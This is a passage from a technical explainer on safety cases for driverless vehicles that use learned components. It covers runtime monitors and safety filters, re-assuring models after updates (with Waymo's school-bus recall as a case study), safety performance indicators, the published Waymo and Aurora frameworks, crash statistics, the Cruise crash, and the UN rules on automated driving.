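Developers who need to rule out an action can block it while the system is running. In the Simplex architecture, the runtime monitor does this by switching to the simpler controller, or fallback. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from there. The monitor lets the learned controller act only if the next state will be recoverable, and otherwise the fallback takes over. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it therefore stays in recoverable states whatever the learned controller does. Zheng and colleagues describe the aim as constraining the learned controller's authority rather than making the controller fully verifiable.

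A shield checks each action the learned controller proposes and allows only those that a proof has shown to be safe. In the train examples of *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the fallback when an action is rejected is to brake with maximum force. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the system safe. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested learned controllers with such a filter on real quadrotors that imitated the motion of spacecraft.

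All these designs move the burden of proof from the network to other parts of the system:

| Part | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|
| Monitor | It knows the true state of the system soon enough |
| Switching rule | It acts while the fallback can still recover |
| Fallback | It keeps the system safe from every state in which it may take over |

The switching rule is easy to get wrong. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and switches at exactly 1 metre from the wall, it may be too late. Before the next check, the learned controller could accelerate to 2.2 m/s and cover 0.21 metres, and the robot would then need another 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at 1.42 metres or more from the wall.

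### Results from a rover, a pendulum and a fighter jet

Nesti and colleagues put their trained network on a real rover and added a monitor with three zones around the vehicle. The outer two limit its speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the innermost triggers a stop that a person must acknowledge. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor commanded a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In another run, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor slowed the rover where the walls were close, and it finished the 20-metre course without an emergency stop.

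These runs show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate. The team set the speed limits by experiment because the floor was slippery, so a different floor would need new tests. The monitor and the network also use the same laser measurements, so both would miss a glass door that the laser failed to detect.

The same researchers balanced a pendulum with a second learned controller. The monitor calculates whether the pendulum is still in a region from which the fallback can recover it. Strictly, the monitor should predict the next state, for the same reason as in the wall example. They left this out because computing time was limited and the estimated region was cautious, and they report that the omission never caused a problem. They checked the region by sampling its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and acknowledge that this gives no absolute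 guarantee.

Safety filters have also been tested in real flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests on a modified F-16 fighter jet in which a human pilot, not a learned controller, deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The filter kept the aircraft above the minimum altitude and inside its permitted airspace. Its commands never exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit, but the aircraft briefly did by a fraction of a g, because the real actuators behaved differently from the simplified model used in the proof. A safety margin or a better model would fix this, but engineers need flight tests to determine the size of the margin. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning that flew under a similar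 filter in a simulation of the same aircraft.

The monitor also needs a hazard analysis. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, did one for a proposed test in which a learned controller flies an aircraft into formation behind another. They require the monitor's manoeuvres to stay within the limits of the airframe and the pilot. They also require acceptable rates for missed dangers and needless interventions, and a plan for the monitor breaking down. Before each test, the crew must check that the aircraft is far enough from the other one for the monitor to prevent a collision. The monitor does not stop the aircraft from lingering in the other's jet wash, which can cause a loss of control. In the test, a human safety pilot would watch for that, so an aircraft without a pilot would need another safeguard.

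## What happens to the case when the model is updated?

A safety case describes one version of a system, but companies keep changing the software in their vehicles. After an update, the evidence may describe a model that no vehicle still runs. Learned components make this worse because retraining usually changes most of a network's weights at once. A team might add images of cyclists in the rain to the training data and make the network worse at recognising people on crutches in sunshine.

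Average accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose a team retrains a pedestrian detector and tests both versions on the same 100,000 encounters:

| | Encounters | Old model misses | New model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 100 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 990 (1%) | 495 (0.5%) |
| All pedestrians | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 595 (0.6%) |

The overall miss rate falls by 40%, but the new model is ten times as likely to miss a wheelchair user. A smaller test could easily fail to reveal this. A random sample of 1,000 encounters would include only about 10 wheelchair users, and the new model has a 35% chance of detecting all 10. In a targeted test with 300 wheelchair users, the team would expect 30 misses from the new model, compared with 3 from the old one.

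### Deciding what to test again

For the braking car with a retrained detector, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Record what changed, why, and which versions of the software are involved.
2. Find the affected claims, a step called change-impact analysis. These include claims about parts of the car that use the detector's output, even if nobody has edited those parts.
3. Decide which evidence is still valid.
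4. Run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find anything that has become worse. Add targeted tests for the reason behind the update and for groups such as wheelchair users.
5. Release the update to a few cars first, then to more.
6. Monitor the cars, and restore the old version or narrow the ODD if a claim fails.

Step 3 often means keeping part of a piece of evidence and replacing the rest:

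| Evidence | What the team can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The known hazards, if the car's task and roads are the same | The search for new ways to fail |
| Track tests | Stopping distances once the brakes are on | Runs that depended on the detector |
| Verification data | Images and labels | The test results |
| Robustness proof | The property and the set of inputs | The proof, because the weights have changed |
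| Runtime monitor | The design | The thresholds, if the monitor examines the detector's output |
| Road records | How often each situation occurs | The failure rate |

A staged release helps only if the first stage is large enough. If an update causes a failure in 1 encounter out of 500, a stage with 100 encounters has an 18% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,500 encounters.

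Restoring the old version of the model brings back the faults that the update corrected, and the old version may not work with newer maps or sensors.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

A software update to Waymo's driverless taxis created a hazard. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of the taxis drove on. They already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car while children might still be crossing.

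The report doesn't say whether the new prediction method was a learned model. Either way, the change exposed a danger in features that had not caused this behaviour before. Testing only the accuracy of the predictions could have missed the danger, because it arose from how the car used them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
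| 17 October | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall was adequate |

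NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes the October investigation to media reports. Waymo had already found the first event through its own monitoring. The fix made cars prioritize staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way for other vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It owned every affected car and had already updated them all, so the recall required no further repairs.

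Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district in Texas had counted five more incidents after Waymo told it that the updates were installed. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* dates that message to 5 November, when installation had only begun, so some of the five incidents may have involved cars without the fix.

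That can't explain the incidents in 2026. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes one from 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

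This failure was different from the one in the recall. The fix could have worked as intended and still left the car's behaviour unsafe, because the relevant claim, that the car stays stopped until the bus withdraws its signals, depends on the remote assistants as well as the software. A regression test of the recalled defect would not have involved the assistants.

### What the November 2026 query means

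The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA found that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

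A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed, though it can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall. The majority figure doesn't settle whether the fix failed either. The faulty release was in wide use for about 9 weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, while the period from then until the query included perhaps 35 weeks of school. If there was one incident a week before the fix and the rate then fell by 70%, there would be about 9 incidents before and 10 or 11 after. NHTSA has kept the total number confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

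Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, and there are few school buses to pass in the summer. The most useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of encounters.

Philip Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully address the problem. The January incident supports this if the problem is cars passing school buses for any reason, but it doesn't show that the software fix failed to correct the defect described in the recall report.

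Waymo could also have narrowed its ODD. The Austin district asked it to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Quartz reports that Waymo refused. Waymo did restrict operations for two later defects. According to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026), it tightened its weather limits while it developed a remedy for software that could let cars drive into standing water. According to another NHTSA notice, it restricted freeway driving because cars could enter closed construction zones.

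### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is used during operation to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The idea comes from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against a particular claim. For a claim about stopping for school buses, the measurement could be the share of encounters in which the car moves off before the bus retracts its stop arm.

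Lagging indicators, such as crashes, record harm or failures that have already happened. Leading indicators, such as a rise in uncertain detections, are meant to give earlier warning. Either kind needs a planned response. Waymo detected the first school-bus event through monitoring, but eight weeks passed before every car had the fix. A safety case could specify in advance that the cars will avoid school buses after such an event until engineers have found the cause.

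A dynamic safety case changes in response to operating data. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes several later versions. One uses counts from operation to update the estimated probabilities of failure. Another adds indicators that check whether the other indicators are working.

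Herd and Heinemann's own method represents confidence in a claim as belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r observations for the claim and s against it,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2).

Suppose a claim has 45 observations for it and 3 against, so belief is 45/50 = 0.90. One of the next ten camera frames violates the indicator. Adding the new counts gives 54 for and 4 against, which leaves belief at 54/60 = 0.90. Herd and Heinemann want every violation to have an immediate effect, so they then move some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator, which is 1/12 for these ten frames. If the method moves exactly a twelfth of the belief, belief falls to 0.825, and it takes five groups of ten frames without a violation to bring it back above 0.90.

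The method was tested in the CARLA simulator on a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests, the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. When it missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others, belief in the claim about its performance dropped and then recovered slowly. In a scenario without violations, belief rose. A short night-time scenario left more uncertainty because it supplied little evidence.

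The experiment shows that the calculation responds as intended, but the indicator is weak. A frame counts as a violation only if the network misses at least half the cones. A network that missed 4 out of 10 cones in every frame would have a recall of 60% and never violate the indicator. Frames with no cones count as successes, so driving on roads without cones could increase confidence in the cone detector.

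The simulator also supplied the true positions of the cones, which a real car wouldn't know. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the method depends on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds. They assume successive groups of frames are independent, but plan to relax this assumption.

### Automating change-impact analysis

Software can track which evidence an update has made obsolete. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) applied such a tool to a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. They wrote the safety argument as logical rules in which each claim depends on other claims, files or the results of testing tools.

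In one example, an engineer changes the car's requirements. The Evidential Tool Bus finds four claims that the change affects directly, including the top-level safety claim, and rechecks them. Five other claims, including those about perception and planning, depend on the results. If the revised requirements lead to the same formal specification as before, the tool does not need to recheck those five.

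Sorokin and colleagues call this work preliminary. They demonstrated the connection with one testing tool, OpenSBT, which searches a simulator for situations where the car fails. They did not measure how much time the system saved. Engineers still have to write the rules by hand, which may be difficult for a large safety case.

The example also shows that up-to-date evidence can be poor evidence. The printed code records the testing claim as soon as OpenSBT returns its files, without checking their contents. Those files list critical situations, so a new list of failures could count as support for the claim. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether individual claims are valid, and suggest adding confidence scores.

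### Rules for software updates

UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, requires manufacturers to have a management system for software updates. They must identify the vehicles that will receive an update, check that it is compatible with them, and examine its effects on other systems. They must also assess whether it affects anything that an authority has approved, in which case they may need a new or extended approval. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This safeguard does not help if a new model installs correctly but drives worse than the old one.

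The United States does not use this approval system. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

NHTSA can still demand detailed records. In its December 2025 request, it asked Waymo to list every relevant change since March 2020 and to give the reason for it, the versions before and after, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version. It also asked about relevant changes Waymo might make in the next 120 days. A company that followed the first two steps of the procedure above would already have much of this information.

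### How much old evidence can a company reuse?

Sorokin and colleagues want to repeat only the work that a change affects, because rebuilding a whole safety case for every update takes too much time and money. This is reasonable for evidence with known dependencies, such as a brake test that doesn't involve the detector. But the tool can follow only the dependencies that engineers have written down. In the parking example, the planning claim depends on the planner and its specification, so retraining the detector would not trigger a new check of that claim. Tests of the whole car would have to catch a problem like Waymo's, in which new predictions made an old feature dangerous, so a team should repeat those tests even when the change looks small.

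Reusing a measured failure rate is harder to justify. To support the braking car's limit of 10⁻⁵, the team would have to show that the new model almost never fails where the old one succeeded. As with matched simulation runs, that means testing both models on about 300,000 encounters. The team can't reuse the old results, but it may already have recordings of that many encounters from testing the old model, and can run the new detector on them without more driving. The recordings are less useful for a new planner, because they don't show how other road users would have reacted to different driving.

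Evidence from driving itself is the hardest to handle after an update. Suppose a company's fleet covers 10 million km a month and is updated every month, and the company has to show fewer than one serious collision per 100 million km. By the 3/n rule, that takes 300 million km without such a collision, or 30 months of driving. If every update resets the count, the company can never make the claim from road data, but if the count carries over, most of the distance comes from models it has replaced.

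One compromise is to give older evidence less weight. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty as evidence becomes stale, and a company could do the same after an update. But if each update leaves earlier driving with 80% of its previous weight, the weighted total can never exceed 50 million km. To reach 300 million km, the company would have to keep about 97% of the weight at each update. It would also need evidence that its updates change the car's behaviour little enough to justify that figure.

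## What have driverless-vehicle companies published?

Outsiders can judge how carefully a company has weighed its evidence only from what the company publishes. Companies publish three kinds of document, which press coverage often confuses. A framework outlines an argument's claims and methods but includes little or no evidence. A safety case contains both the argument and its evidence. Safety statistics are counts of crashes and other outcomes after deployment.

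Waymo and Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, have each published a framework. Waymo has also published a list of release criteria and detailed crash statistics. Neither company has released the full safety case behind its decision to remove the driver, and no public file on Waymo's taxis or Aurora's trucks is comparable to SMIRK's.

### Waymo's 2023 framework

Waymo's top-level claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety in the car industry's standards. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards that this claim covers into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as getting too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi fleet, such as a stranger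 getting into a car. The layers overlap, and Waymo uses them mainly to divide the work among its teams.

For behavioural hazards, Waymo checks its methods against five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car started the conflict or responded to somebody else's mistake
- whether the method tests obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car is working normally or has a fault
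- whether the result applies to single events or only to averages

Waymo's collision avoidance tests put the car in conflicts that another road user starts, with all the car's equipment working. The second, third and fourth dimensions alone give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, and these tests cover one of them. Other methods have to cover conflicts that the car starts and those in which a sensor has failed. The grid is a good way to find such gaps, but a filled cell may still contain weak evidence.

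The framework also addresses safety at each stage of a lifecycle. During development, engineers build safety into the design. Before a release, they predict how the new version will perform, using simulation, tests and driving by earlier versions. After the release, they compare the prediction with what happens on the road and become more confident as the mileage increases.

Waymo tests the argument itself through what it calls a case credibility assessment. If the case claimed that the cars will have fewer collisions than human drivers, reviewers would ask whether a collision rate is a reasonable measure, whether somebody has justified the target, and whether this claim and the others add up to absence of unreasonable risk. They would then examine the evidence by asking how rigorous the simulations were and whether the simulations covered every kind of road in the operational design domain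 (ODD). Finally, they would check that staff had followed the written procedures.

Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the common worry that companies put only favourable evidence into a safety case, and hope that publishing the method will counter it. This would work much like registering a scientific experiment in advance, except that readers of a registered experiment eventually see the results. Waymo has published results from individual methods, including the collision avoidance tests, but not the outcome of the credibility assessment. The company describes the 2023 document as "a methods paper, not a results paper".

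### The twelve release criteria

Two years later Waymo explained how it decides whether a new version may carry passengers. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo asks |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Have engineers analysed hazards from malfunctions, inadequate functions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse, and reduced the risks that exceed the target? |
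| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily could an attacker exploit each weakness, and how much harm would follow? |
| 3. Verification and validation | Has each requirement passed a measurable test, and how risky are those that have not? |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | When others cause a conflict, does the car do well enough against a reference model of driving? |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | How do predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, compare with a human benchmark? |
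| 6. Impeded progress | How often, and for how long, does the car stop improperly, drive too slowly or get stranded? |
| 7. Rules of the road | Does the car pass tests of the traffic rules, and how often does it break important ones? |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Taking all the criteria together, how does it behave near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? |
| 9. High severity | Do the tests cover foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how fast are new ones turning up? |
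| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Has somebody rated each reported bug by its worst plausible result and dealt with it? |
| 11. Risk management | Has somebody approved each remaining risk above "very low", and are the fixes on schedule? |
| 12. Field safety | Can staff spot new dangers in service and, if necessary, suspend the service? |

The reference model in the fourth criterion can be NIEON, Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. NIEON is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

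Three groups at Waymo take part in the decision to approve a release. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has been enough to block a release.

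The Board also decides how widely to deploy. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, release the software to a few cars at first, limit the fleet's total mileage, or allow more mileage in one city than in another. For example, if Waymo expected at most one serious crash in 10 million miles, a limit of 1 million miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes to at most 0.1. The limit gives Waymo time to find out if the prediction was wrong, but it doesn't make a pedestrian who encounters one of the cars any safer, because the risk per mile stays the same.

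The twelve criteria are far more informative than a general promise to test thoroughly, but Waymo left out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell whether the targets are demanding or whether the cars pass comfortably. Even with the targets, outsiders couldn't reproduce the decision, because the Board combines the results by judgement. Waymo argues that engineers cannot yet combine such different risks into a single figure. This seems a fair position, since Zheng and colleagues opposed a single confidence score for similar reasons, but it makes it more important to know who the judges are and how independent they are. Waymo says that a team separate from the owners of the methods writes the safety case, the company's own experts check it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

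Neither paper has a separate test for learned components. Waymo wrote the criteria to suit any technical design, so they mostly concern what the whole car does. If a perception network missed construction workers, as SMIRK's did because of its monitor, the failure might show up under vulnerable road users, or in the hazard analysis as an inadequate function. But no criterion covers where the training images came from, whether the verification data were independent, or which groups of pedestrians the data lack. Waymo may well hold that evidence, but these documents don't contain the AMLAS chain from data to deployed model.

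### Aurora's public argument

Aurora put the outline of its argument online in 2021, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- **Proficient:** The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- **Fail-safe:** It is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** The company evaluates and corrects the safety problems it finds.
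- **Resilient:** The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and in events nobody can avoid.
- **Trustworthy:** The company itself deserves trust.

The diagram continues for many levels below these. A reviewer can see the logic of Aurora's argument more directly than Waymo's, and can point to a particular claim as missing or badly worded. But the public version omits the evidence, so a reader can't tell whether a thousand tests or none support a claim that the truck responds correctly to a stopped vehicle.

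Aurora made completing its safety case a condition for launch. It tracked progress with an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", a percentage that rose as staff completed the claims for the route between Dallas and Houston. In spring 2025 the company announced that it had closed the safety case for that route and began hauling freight without a driver. The percentage measured completed work rather than the probability that the truck was safe, and even at 99% the unfinished work could have included the most important claim.

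Weeks after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Paccar, which made the truck, had asked for this because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the observer was not needed for safety and that the truck still did all the driving. Outsiders could not tell which company was right, because neither had published the evidence needed to judge.

Aurora calls its approach to learned components "verifiable AI". Learned models propose and rank possible manoeuvres, and fixed rules limit which ones the models may choose. These rules depend on correct perception, as do the shields described in the section on reinforcement learning.

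Other companies have published parts of a safety argument. Mobileye's papers on its two sensing channels explain in more detail than Waymo's or Aurora's how perception errors combine. Gatik, another driverless-truck company, has announced a framework for assessing its safety case, though such a framework is useful only once someone reports the result. Favarò and colleagues cite it as a commitment to validating the company's safety decision.

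### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's strongest public evidence is its driving record. In 2025 its researchers compared how often its vehicles crashed over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same areas. The vehicles drove those miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to the end of January 2025.

| Type of crash | Reduction against the human benchmark |
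|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% |

Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. By June 2025 the total had reached 96 million miles. Waymo then reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark, and 80% fewer with any injury.

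The human benchmark needs several adjustments. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so the researchers raised the human figures. They also left out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars had hardly driven, and adjusted for the parts of each city where the taxis spent most of their time. Each adjustment required judgement by people who worked for Waymo, but only a very large error would erase a gap of 80%. The size of the gap also partly answers the objection that the average driver is too easy to beat, because a careful driver would need less than a fifth of the average rate of injury crashes to match the taxis.

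A lower death rate is harder to demonstrate. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower, so Waymo's 96 million miles would have been too few even with no deaths. Those miles were also driven on many software releases, so they are better evidence about Waymo's process for producing releases than about the version on the road today.

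### What outcomes add to the argument

A safety case written before deployment contains predictions, which can prove wrong even when the safety record is good. Suppose a company predicts 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers have 4. After 20 million miles, it expects 10 crashes but has 20. That is still a quarter of the human rate. But if the prediction were correct, the chance of 20 or more crashes would be only about 1 in 300, so something in the safety case is probably wrong. Perhaps the simulator makes other drivers more polite than they really are. The company should find the error before using the same simulator to approve driving in snow.

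Outcomes can't replace the earlier safety argument, because somebody had to decide that the first million miles were safe enough to drive before there were any outcomes. Outcomes also don't reveal dangers that have not yet caused harm. For example, Waymo's crash rate did not change when its taxis passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. Favarò and colleagues similarly insist on judging single events as well as averages.

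### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was designed to clear the lane after such a collision. The woman's legs were in view of one of its cameras, but the software did not track her.

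In a simple crash table, this is one collision that a human driver started. A safety case has to follow it further:

| Moment | What happened | Claim the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The taxi detected a collision and stopped | The car recognises that it has hit something |
| Diagnosis | The software classified the impact wrongly | The car knows what it hit, or acts on the worst plausible answer |
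| Next move | The taxi pulled over with the woman underneath | The car stays still until it has ruled out a trapped person |
| Report | Cruise did not clearly tell officials about the dragging | The company gives the authorities a complete account |

Getting out of traffic is normally a safety measure, as it was for the delivery robot in the SACE example. The Cruise crash shows that this manoeuvre needs its own hazard analysis, including the case where the system has misunderstood why it stopped. A simulated test that ends at the first impact would miss this danger, as would a test that scores the car only on how hard it hits. Of the three driving abilities in Waymo's 2023 framework, only obeying the law explicitly covers what the car does after a collision, so a developer using the framework would have to add the post-crash manoeuvre to the list of hazards.

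Aurora's claim that the company is trustworthy, in the last row of the table, needs evidence as much as any claim about braking, because monitoring after deployment supports a safety case only if the operator reports honestly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because of what the company had told officials. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay $500,000.

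### UL 4600 and the UN rules

UL 4600, the American standard behind the safety performance indicators in the previous section, lists the subjects that a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, including refuelling, towing and maintenance. It also calls for independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum detection rate. In the definitions that Favarò and colleagues quote from it, "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk "as determined in the safety case". A company can therefore satisfy the standard with a thorough argument for a level of risk that other people would reject.

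The UN rules of June 2026 set a qualitative level of safety. The draft that a UN working party approved in January requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer must support this with a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the rules apply to any system that does all the driving within its ODD, including one that can ask a human to take over. Testing must combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover foreseeable conditions.

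At a UN session in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This lets companies use new methods and leaves much more to the reviewer's judgment.

The rules consist of two legal instruments with nearly the same technical content:

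| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, which includes the EU, Japan and South Korea | 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada |
| Who reviews the safety case | The national authority that approves vehicle types | An assessor, depending on each country's system |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | A template for national rules |
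| Status in early December 2026 | Awaiting the end of an objection period | Established on 24 June 2026 |

Regulation 185 was still a draft after the June vote, according to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July. It will become law at the end of January 2027, six months after the notice, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Countries can also choose not to apply it from that date.

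The global version sets no date by which manufacturers must comply. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it through its own procedures, and must give reasons in writing if it can't. The United States and China both voted for it. China's representative had said in January that China's national rules would add more detailed provisions.

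Under the 1958 treaty, countries accept each other's approvals, so a weak review in one country can put a car on the roads of many. While the rules were being drafted, Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive an approval needed the required expertise. The British representative replied that only those granting one did, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The system's strength will therefore depend on which authorities manufacturers choose to apply to. In February 2026, how much of the safety case a manufacturer must document was still under discussion. Official guidance is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

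### Who should see the evidence?

Companies have reasons to keep a safety case private. It describes the product's design in detail, which could help competitors. Waymo's second criterion produces a list of security weaknesses that attackers could use. Companies also worry about liability, as those behind SMIRK did. Waymo gives a different reason for its missing targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on which measures to use before they agree on minimum values.

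In 2021 Waymo proposed that, as a first step in regulation, American manufacturers should certify their own safety cases. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, objects to letting manufacturers judge their own safety cases. It warned NHTSA, in comments on the draft UN rules, that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants the agency or independent experts to assess the cases, and the agency to explain how to measure equivalence to a careful human driver.

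Much of this dispute comes from treating publication and review as the same thing. Trade secrets and security weaknesses are good reasons not to publish a whole safety case, but weak reasons to withhold it from an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Regulation 185 relies on that kind of access. The assessor's independence still needs protecting, because an assessor whom the manufacturer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient.

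Companies could publish some facts without revealing their designs. Consumer Reports asks for the miles driven with the system engaged, because a crash count means little without them. It also wants each incident report to state whether the car had left its ODD, whether a relevant part had failed, whether the car had tried to reach a safe stop, and whether a remote assistant was involved. Reporting whether the car had left its ODD would help test the company's claim about the ODD's boundary. Reporting a remote assistant's involvement would have distinguished the school-bus incident in which an assistant gave the wrong answer from those the software caused by itself. Companies could also publish their release targets, with the measured result beside each one.

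## Can a structured argument justify deep learning in a safety-critical role?

Showing a safety case to an independent assessor helps only if the case is a sound basis for judging safety. Some critics think safety cases are a flawed method in general. Others accept them for conventional machines but doubt that any argument can justify relying on a deep neural network where a mistake could kill someone.

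### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Nancy Leveson of MIT made this confirmation bias a central objection to safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, examined the method after advising the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In a later email debate, Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers have the same bias as authors. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents.

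The worst known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes his verdict that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and essentially a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave a false sense of security.

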